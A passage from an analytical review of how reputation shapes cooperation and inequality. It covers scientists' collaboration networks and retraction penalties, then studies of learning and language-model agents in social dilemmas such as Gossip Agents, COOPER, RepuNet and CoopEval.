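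Ventura built the networks by preferential attachment, in which newcomers are more likely to link to scientists who already have many ties. As a result, most scientists have one or two collaborators and a few have many. With 100 scientists and L = 0.1, 72% ended up demanding half, 19% the low share and 9% the high share. Those who demanded the high share had 3.6 collaborators on average, while those who demanded the low share had 1.24. When every scientist had the same number of collaborators, all of them demanded half.

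A scientist with only one collaborator has to adapt to that collaborator's demand, and the best reply to a high demand is a low one. With many collaborators, a scientist faces a mixture of demands. The next table shows what each choice earns on average per collaborator when the others choose at random.

| Demand | L = 0.1 | L = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low share | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.33 |
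| High share | 0.30 | 0.20 |

When the low share, L, is 0.1, well-connected scientists have little reason to accept it, and their less connected partners adapt by accepting it themselves. When L is 0.4, a low demand is safe and gives up little, so well-connected scientists tend to make one and their partners get more. Less connected scientists therefore lose out when the gap between the high and low shares is largest.

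The same pattern appeared when Ventura ran the model on two real networks. In the network of co-authors around the mathematician Paul Erdős, with L at 0.1, scientists demanding the high share had 10.9 collaborators on average and those accepting the low share had one. In a network of physicists working on relativity and cosmology, the averages were 7.9 and 3.1.

Payoffs in the artificial networks had a Gini coefficient of about 0.52 when L was 0.1 and 0.40 when it was 0.4. Most of this inequality comes from differences in the number of projects rather than the division of credit. In a large network of this kind, the Gini coefficient for the number of collaborators is about 0.42, so total payoffs would be almost as unequal if everyone split the credit evenly. Scientists in Ventura's model also cannot leave their collaborators. If they could, those receiving a tenth of the credit might abandon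 a well-connected partner when a better one was available, as visitors abandon bullies in the model of Foley and colleagues.

### Who takes the blame for a retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells the whole field that something was wrong with the work. Researchers can therefore use retractions to study reputational penalties in real collaboration networks, although retractions are an imperfect record of defection. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) attribute about 23% of the retractions in their sample to misconduct, 33% to plagiarism, 24% to mistakes, and the rest to other reasons.

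Jin and colleagues asked whether eminent scientists escape the blame when a team's paper is retracted. They found 489 retracted papers with several authors, none of whom had been involved in any other retraction between 1993 and 2009. Their main analysis used the 280 cases in which the authors had not reported the error themselves. They matched each author's earlier papers with others from the same field and year that had similar citation histories, then compared citations to the two sets after the retraction. The earlier papers had not changed, so any relative fall in their citations should reflect a loss of reputation.

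Less established authors lost a substantial number of citations, while eminent ones lost few or none. Less established authors lost more if they had an eminent co-author and less if they had a co-author with no previous publications. Jin and colleagues call this a reverse Matthew effect, because eminent scientists get more of the credit for good work and less of the blame for bad work.

Readers may simply be drawing sensible conclusions from what they already believe about each author. In a simplified example, a paper has two authors and fails if at least one of them is careless. Readers initially think an ordinary author has a 20% chance of being careless. After a retraction, how strongly they suspect that author depends on what they already believed about the co-author.

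| Co-author | Initial suspicion of co-author | Later suspicion of ordinary author | Later suspicion of co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent | 2% | 93% | 9% |
| Equally established | 20% | 56% | 56% |
| Unknown newcomer | 40% | 38% | 77% |

An ordinary author looks almost certainly guilty beside an eminent colleague, even though readers have learned nothing specific about either. Such inferences may be right on average, but when the eminent author is at fault, readers wrongly penalize the ordinary one.

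Eminence protects an author only while it is unclear who was responsible. Jin and colleagues found that earlier reputation no longer mattered among authors with several retractions, where the culprit is obvious. They also cite a 2017 study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, which found that eminent scientists were penalized especially harshly in cases of fraud or misconduct. That study compared different retractions and mostly followed team leaders, whereas Jin and colleagues compared coauthors of the same paper.

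Scientists can also lose collaborators or careers. Memon and colleagues followed authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015, excluding most who had more than one retraction. Of the authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, about 46% did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. Those who stopped the year before cannot have been reacting to the published notice, though their colleagues may already have known of the problem. The researchers could match 2,743 authors with similar scientists, and these authors also stopped publishing earlier than their counterparts.

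Authors within three years of their first publication were much more likely to leave than more experienced ones. The difference between authors with retractions and their counterparts also grew with the attention a retraction received online. About three quarters of retracted papers received no such attention in the six months before and after the retraction, so few people may have heard about them.

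Authors who continued publishing after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones than similar scientists without a retraction. This is the opposite of what we would expect if retractions drove collaborators away, but the comparison leaves out authors who stopped publishing. Those who continued may have been able to do so because their collaborators stood by them. The collaborators they kept were generally less senior and less productive than those their counterparts kept, while their new collaborators had more impact.

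Some very successful scientists have had papers retracted. According to *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, 3.3% of the most-cited scientists over whole careers had at least one retraction, as did 4.0% of the most-cited scientists in 2023. These figures do not show how much the retractions hurt them. Many scientists also keep citing retracted papers without knowing they were retracted.

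### When rewards concentrate

In a reply to Frey and van de Rijt, Tsvetkova concludes from her reanalysis that reputation-driven inequality is rare in most cooperation networks. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrasting results.

| Study | Can one agent take most of the business? | Who chooses partners? | Do agents have equal means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and van de Rijt | Yes | Buyers only | Yes, within each role |
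| Hackel and Zaki, second experiment | Yes | Investors only | No |
| Stallen and colleagues | No, one partner a round | Both sides | No |
| Partner-choice experiments in Tsvetkova's reanalysis | Rarely | Both sides | Mostly |

In symmetrical networks that limit the number of partners, a popular agent soon reaches the limit, so others have to look elsewhere and can discover that less popular agents are also reliable. In a market where only buyers choose, an ignored seller cannot do anything to get noticed. Tsvetkova adds that the correspondence between cooperation and payoff means less in such a market, because an agent that nobody chooses never has the chance to cooperate.

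Limiting how much business one agent can take would spread rewards more evenly, but it could weaken the penalty for cheating. If each seller in Frey and van de Rijt's market could serve only every second buyer, a favoured seller would expect about 45 extra points from later sales instead of 100. This would still deter cheating for a gain of 30 points, but not for a gain of 50. Assigning partners at random also prevents concentration. Tsvetkova mentions ride-hailing services, which match drivers and passengers partly by availability. With the laboratory market's payoffs, however, spreading sales evenly would weaken the threat of losing future customers even more than the limit would.

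Limiting the number of partners does not protect agents with few resources. In the experiment by Stallen and colleagues, everyone had exactly one partner at a time and both sides had a say in the pairing, yet the Gini coefficient was far higher than when partners were assigned. When the most valuable participants paired with each other, the others could no longer partner with them.

Defectors benefit most directly if penalties become weaker as status rises. In the earlier toy calculation, a lead grew by a share a each round and shrank by a share p. Suppose that a is still 0.10, but that p now falls as the lead L gets larger:

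$$p(L) = \frac{0.15}{1 + L/20}$$

The two rates are equal at a lead of 10. A lead of 5 shrinks by 2% in the next round and keeps shrinking, while a lead of 15 grows by about 1.4% and keeps growing. Such a reputation system would hold back agents with small leads but not those already far ahead. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the protection depends on doubt about who was responsible, so clear records of who contributed what might restore part of the penalty.

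## Reputation in populations of learning AI agents

In most of the simulations so far, agents followed rules that a programmer wrote or copied whoever earned more. AI agents can also learn from their own experience whether a good reputation is worth having. Like the agents of Foley and colleagues, they can use reinforcement learning, repeating choices that brought high rewards, but they also learn to take future rewards into account. A reward counts for slightly less with each step of delay, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. With agents built on large language models, researchers usually describe the game in words, and the model decides without further training.

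### Reputation as information and as reward

Designers can let a learning agent see other agents' reputations before it acts. The agent may then learn to refuse to work with known defectors, which imposes a reputational penalty on them. Designers can also add an agent's own reputation to its reward. This gives the agent a reason to cooperate even if no other agent reacts to its behavior, so its cooperation is weak evidence that penalties from others work.

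Building reputation into the reward can also backfire. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticise an earlier method, LR2, that multiplies each payoff by a factor that rises from 0 for agents with the worst reputation to 1 for those with the best. If an agent loses 0.3 by helping and gets nothing back, its reward is −0.3 with the best reputation, −0.15 with a neutral one and 0 with the worst. The agents with the best reputations therefore get the strongest signal to stop helping.

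Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, use reputation both as information and as reward. Each agent keeps a private opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1. When it sees another agent do something good or bad, it receives a signal of +1 or −1 and updates its opinion:

$$\text{new opinion} = \alpha\times\text{old opinion} + (1-\alpha)\times\text{signal}$$

An agent that sees nothing relevant keeps its current opinion. Each agent then replaces its opinion with the average opinion of all agents, itself included, within a distance that Wu and Silva call the broadcast radius. Opinions stay private when the radius is zero, and all agents share the same average when it is infinite.

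Averaging spreads an opinion but also dilutes it. If α is 0.8, an agent with a neutral opinion of a defector lowers it to −0.2 after witnessing one bad act. If it then gossips with four others who saw nothing, all five end up at −0.04.

Each agent's reward is its payoff from the game plus its reputation, which is the average of everyone's opinions of it over recent updates. Wu and Silva calculate this bonus from the whole population's opinions even when agents keep those opinions private.

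### Cooperation with a bonus for reputation

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma version, 15 agents played at three randomly assigned tables of five. Each agent chose one action towards its four tablemates and received the average payoff, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Before choosing, it saw its own reputation and its opinions of its tablemates. An agent that cooperated received a positive signal from every tablemate, while one that defected received a negative signal only from tablemates who had cooperated.

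Over ten runs, agents with reputation learned to cooperate in about 95% of rounds. Baseline agents, which learned from the game's payoffs alone, consistently defected. The broadcast radius made little difference, although agents learned more slowly and less consistently when they shared opinions with the whole population. Wu and Silva suggest the radius mattered little because agents learned enough about each other first-hand. Each agent meets four others per round, so after ten rounds it has about a 3.5% chance of not having met a particular agent, and an episode lasts 1,000 rounds. Wu and Silva tested two local radii and population-wide sharing, but not agents that kept their opinions private, so the results do not show whether agents in this game needed gossip.

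The bonus alone could explain the cooperation. Suppose an agent's tablemates always cooperate, whatever its reputation. If it always defects, it earns 3 per round from the game, but its reputation falls towards −1, so its total falls towards 2. If it always cooperates, it earns 2 from the game and its reputation rises towards 1, so its total rises towards 3. It does better to cooperate even though no other agent penalises defection. The baseline agents had neither the bonus nor the information, so comparing them with the others cannot separate their effects. Wu and Silva could have separated them by showing agents each other's reputations without adding the bonus.

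### More apples, shared less equally

The second game, Harvest, is played on a grid, where ten agents collect apples for one point each. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area where agents have taken them all. An agent can fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. In earlier work, agents first overharvested, then learned to use the beam to keep competitors away from the remaining apples.

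An agent saw others in yellow if its opinion of them was neutral or good, and in red if it was bad. Fixed rules determined the signals:

| What an agent saw another do | Signal |
|---|---|
| Eat one of the last two apples in view | −1 |
| Stand beside one of the last two apples without eating it | +1 |
| Be present where no apples were left | −1 |
| Fire at an agent with a neutral or good reputation | −1 |
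| Fire at an agent with a bad reputation | None |

Agents with reputation collected an average of more than 110 apples each per episode over ten runs. In the baseline, the average peaked at about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 as agents learned to strip the field of apples. Average returns were highest when all agents shared opinions.

Here the reputation bonus could exceed the reward from collecting apples. An agent that collects 110 apples in 1,000 steps earns an average of 0.11 per step from them, while a reputation of just 0.2 adds 0.2 per step. Agents may have spared the last apples mainly because the bonus rewarded them for doing so.

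Comparing the three versions with reputation is more informative, because agents in all of them receive the bonus and only how widely opinions are shared differs. Wu and Silva measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the apples each agent collected. Equality was similar to the baseline with private opinions and with local gossip, but lower with population-wide sharing. Local gossip also achieved most of the gains in sustainability. These comparisons come from plotted curves, and the paper gives no exact figures for equality.

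One possible reason, Wu and Silva suggest, is that agents with a bad reputation cannot recover when everybody recognises them. Any agent can fire at them without harming its own reputation, and agents did aim the beam at those with bad reputations most accurately under population-wide sharing. The rules for forming opinions make this explanation plausible. An agent that is out of play cannot collect apples or be seen sparing them. Since opinions don't change without new evidence, its bad reputation lasts until it returns, when others may fire at it again.

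Wu and Silva did not follow individual agents to test this. The agents with the fewest apples may have been the ones with bad reputations, but a few agents may also have pulled ahead because there were more apples to collect. Equality may also have fallen without any agent becoming poorer, since an agent with a return of 55, half the average of 110, would still have more than the average agent in the baseline.

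### Agents that learn how to judge

Agents in *Gossip Agents* learn how to act, but the designers define good behaviour. With COOPER, a method from Song and colleagues, agents learn both how to act and how to judge behaviour from the game's payoffs, with no bonus for reputation. Each agent has one module that combines its neighbours' opinions with its own, another that revises its opinion of a partner after they play, and a third that chooses its actions.

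Ten agents gossiped along a fixed network but played with random partners. Most experiments used a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, with results averaged over six runs. With these values, the simple condition for indirect reciprocity requires a partner to know an agent's reputation more than 60% of the time.

COOPER agents cooperated 73% of the time on a scale-free network, which has a few well-connected hubs and many agents with few ties. Agents using LR2 or PPO, a standard learning method, cooperated less. COOPER agents also cooperated less when Song and colleagues removed the gossip module, and cooperation never emerged when they removed the module that learns from first-hand experience.

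The result depended on several conditions. The next table gives the share of cooperative choices on scale-free networks.

| Condition | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all starting with neutral reputations | 73% |
| 10 agents, all starting with the best reputation | 38% |
| 10 agents, all starting with the worst reputation | 56% |
| 10 agents that could distort their gossip | 47% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
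| 60 agents | 34% |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation falls in larger populations because news takes longer to travel. In a network of 10, an opinion takes about 1.6 steps to reach another agent, compared with about 3 in a network of 60. They gave all three populations the same amount of training, so the larger ones might also have needed more training.

The agents learned rules that do not resemble familiar social norms. Where everyone could gossip with everyone, agents tended to alternate between helping and refusing. After helping a partner, an agent lowered its opinion of that partner by about 1 and refused to help next time. After refusing, it raised its opinion by about 1 and then helped again. Two such agents help each other in one round and refuse each other in the next, so each averages 0.1 per round, half of what it would earn if both always helped.

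Song and colleagues describe this behaviour as an equilibrium, but their example covers only an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule. That agent earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3, which gives it the same total as if it had never defected. A permanent defector would do better, because its partner's opinion of it depends on the partner's own actions, so the partner keeps helping every other round.

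| | Odd rounds | Even rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two agents who follow the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Permanent defector | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Its partner | −0.3 | 0 | −0.15 |

This calculation uses the paper's simplified rule, and trained agents might respond differently to one that never helps. Still, high cooperation among COOPER agents is not good evidence that reputation would hold back a defector.

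On scale-free networks, hubs and peripheral agents learned different rules. Hubs behaved much like agents in the fully connected network. Peripheral agents nearly always helped, except after a round of mutual help, when they helped only some of the time. Song and colleagues attribute this difference to hubs hearing from many agents, while peripheral agents rely more on their own experience. If hubs refuse more often, they may also earn more at the expense of peripheral agents. This is a guess, because Song and colleagues report average rewards but not how rewards differed between agents.

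Experiments with one COOPER agent learning among agents with fixed rules provide better evidence of penalties. In one population, the others cooperated only with agents whose reputation was above 0.5. The learner cooperated enough to pass this threshold, and its good opinion of the others then spread until they cooperated among themselves. In another population, two agents always cooperated and seven responded to reputation. The learner exploited the two unconditional cooperators slightly, but held back because constantly defecting against them would have damaged its reputation with the other seven. It received no bonus for reputation, so it could learn this restraint only from how others treated it.

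### Language models that choose their partners

Language models can describe a partner's behaviour in words and draw their own conclusions from it. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) used this ability in RepuNet, a system described in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). After each encounter, an agent writes an assessment of its partner and scores it from −1 to 1. It also estimates how others see it, may gossip, and decides whether to keep the partner for future encounters. Agents can drop a partner after hearing gossip, but must meet another agent before forming a tie with it.

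Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, with descriptions that made some prosocial and others self-interested. The agents faced a Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement about sharing the proceeds. The table gives average cooperation in the last five rounds, over five runs of each version.

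| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents in the last row could remember past interactions and form ties, but had no instructions to assess anyone. In example runs with the full system, cooperators formed dense clusters and agents with low reputations became isolated. These examples come from one of the five runs, and Ren and colleagues do not report how payoffs were distributed, so it is unclear how much isolation reduced the defectors' payoffs or whether it made payoffs less equal.

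Gossip added only two to four percentage points of cooperation. Ren and colleagues count agents' first-hand assessments of their partners as part of reputation, and most of the increase in cooperation seems to have come from having agents write down and use these assessments. Asking agents how others see them may also have encouraged cooperation, but they did not test removing that step alone.

About 90% of gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, and agents gossiped more about those with better reputations. Positive gossip can help cooperators find each other, but it does little to warn agents about defectors.

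### When partners change every round

Reputation increased cooperation much less when language models could not choose their partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six model versions: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player can gain by slightly undercutting the other's price. The experiments included more than 50,000 decisions, with three repetitions of each combination of players and conditions.

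In the reputation conditions, models met a random partner each round and saw that partner's last three rounds. In one version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the repeated-play condition, models kept the same partner. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Condition | Average payoff |
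|---|---|
| Single game, no support | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 |
| Mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 |
| Contract with payments between players | 0.80 |

The gap between the two reputation conditions is within the paper's margins of error (about 0.14 and 0.10). Tewolde and colleagues report average payoffs for each model, but not how unequal payoffs were within a group.

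Reputation did little even though the incentives could support cooperation. The game continued after each round with a probability of 0.8, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma a probability of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation if every partner learns of a defection. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium with either form of reputation. But universal defection can also be an equilibrium, and the models often defected in the first round. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma with reputation, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut its partner 50% to 100% of the time.

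The models penalised defectors, defecting in 80% to 100% of cases when a partner had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent that cooperated could end up worse off than a newcomer.

An agent benefits from cooperating only if partners cooperate sufficiently more often with cooperators than with defectors. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. If partners looked only at the last round, cooperating now would benefit the agent only if there was a next round, which has a probability of 0.8. For the agent to recover the lost point on average, partners would have to cooperate with recent cooperators at least 62.5 percentage points more often than with recent defectors. If they cooperated with 10% of recent defectors, they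 would need to cooperate with about 73% of recent cooperators.

The models' explanations fit this pattern. With reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions, and none gave reciprocity as a reason. In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, models with reputation cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds or when the game was likely to end sooner. An agent should have less reason to protect its reputation in a shorter game, so the models were probably not weighing future losses as the theory assumes.

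Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users moving to the models that earned more. With repeated play, the average payoff rose to 0.99, so selection favoured models that could sustain cooperation. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because partners changed every round and they had no separate payoff for each pairing of models.

RepuNet's agents cooperated far more than those in *CoopEval*, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. RepuNet's agents could drop partners, wrote their own assessments and had personalities, some of them prosocial. Both studies still suggest that language models respond more strongly to how a partner treated them than to what they learn about how it treated others. All six models in *CoopEval* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

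### Prominence without good conduct

When language models choose collaborators, an agent can become prominent without having behaved well. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* studies agents that answer questions together or debate each other. Each network starts with four agents, two of each type, and develops over 100 steps. In each step, an agent writes a message to persuade another to work with it. The recipient decides how much text, how many rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to devote to the exchange.

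Part of the Matthew effect is built into this procedure. Agents meet only a few candidates at a time, and an agent of a prominent type is more likely to be one of them. An agent's chance of being a candidate depends on its type's share of past communication and of the population. If a type accounts for 70% of communication but half of the agents, and the two shares have equal weight, 60% of candidates will be of that type. The agents' choices then determine which type benefits.

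In networks that combined a larger and a smaller model from the same family (GPT-4.1, Gemini or Llama), the larger one usually gained more influence, measured as the ratio of what it sent to what it received. Agents could see one another's model names, so they may have been responding to the names as well as to message quality.

Assigned roles could matter more than ability. When all agents used the same Gemini model, those assigned to explain answers gained more influence than those assigned to check them. The explainers kept this advantage even when the checkers used a stronger model. The study's term for this is a "glass ceiling", because capable agents remain on the margins. False claims then spread more widely over five rounds of communication, while correct answers became rarer. Reducing the weight of messages from explainers to checkers modestly improved accuracy in these networks,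 but similar reductions made results worse where the more reliable agents were already central.

The study proves that, under certain assumptions, each type's share of communication settles at a single stable level, so the gap between the types need not keep growing. An early lead that arises by chance should therefore fade in the long run, while a lead that comes from how agents judge each type persists. However, none of the agents could defect, and the study measured influence instead of payoffs, so it provides evidence about how attention becomes concentrated but only indirect evidence about whether reputation limits defectors.

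### Sharing out tasks by reputation

A system can also prevent well-regarded agents from taking all the work. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 20 GPT-4 agents that bid for household tasks over 50 rounds. The system scores each agent for a task as

$$\text{score} = \lambda_1\times\text{skill match} + \lambda_2\times\text{reputation} - \lambda_3\times\text{current workload}$$

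where the three λs set the weight of each term. An agent's chance of getting the task is proportional to the exponential of its score. After a task, its reputation moves part of the way towards its score for quality and speed.

All agents started with a reputation of 0.5 and ended between 0.43 and 0.56. Differences that small have little influence on which agents get tasks. If all the weights are 1, an agent with a reputation of 0.56 is about 14% more likely to get a task than an equally skilled and equally busy agent at 0.43. One extra task in progress lowers an agent's chance by 63%. The workload term could therefore keep tasks spread out even if reputations differed much more.

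Qi and colleagues measured how rewards were distributed. They calculated each agent's utility as its expected reward minus deductions for workload and missing skills. Average utility rose from 3.34 in the first round to 7.0 by round 46, while its standard deviation fell from 2.41 to 1.92, or from 72% to 27% of the average. But they did not compare the system with one that ignored reputation, so the workload deduction or better matching of skills to tasks could just as well explain these changes.

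The reputation figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Each new task score should move an agent's reputation towards that score. Task scores averaged 0.82, yet the average reputation ended at 0.49, slightly below where it started. In a worked example from rounds 31 and 32, three agents have reputations between 0.72 and 0.84, well above the highest final reputation.

Even if the narrow range is accurate, it provides little evidence about defectors. A formula based on skill match and workload determined whether each task succeeded, so agents could not save effort by working carelessly, and there was no cheating for reputation to penalise.
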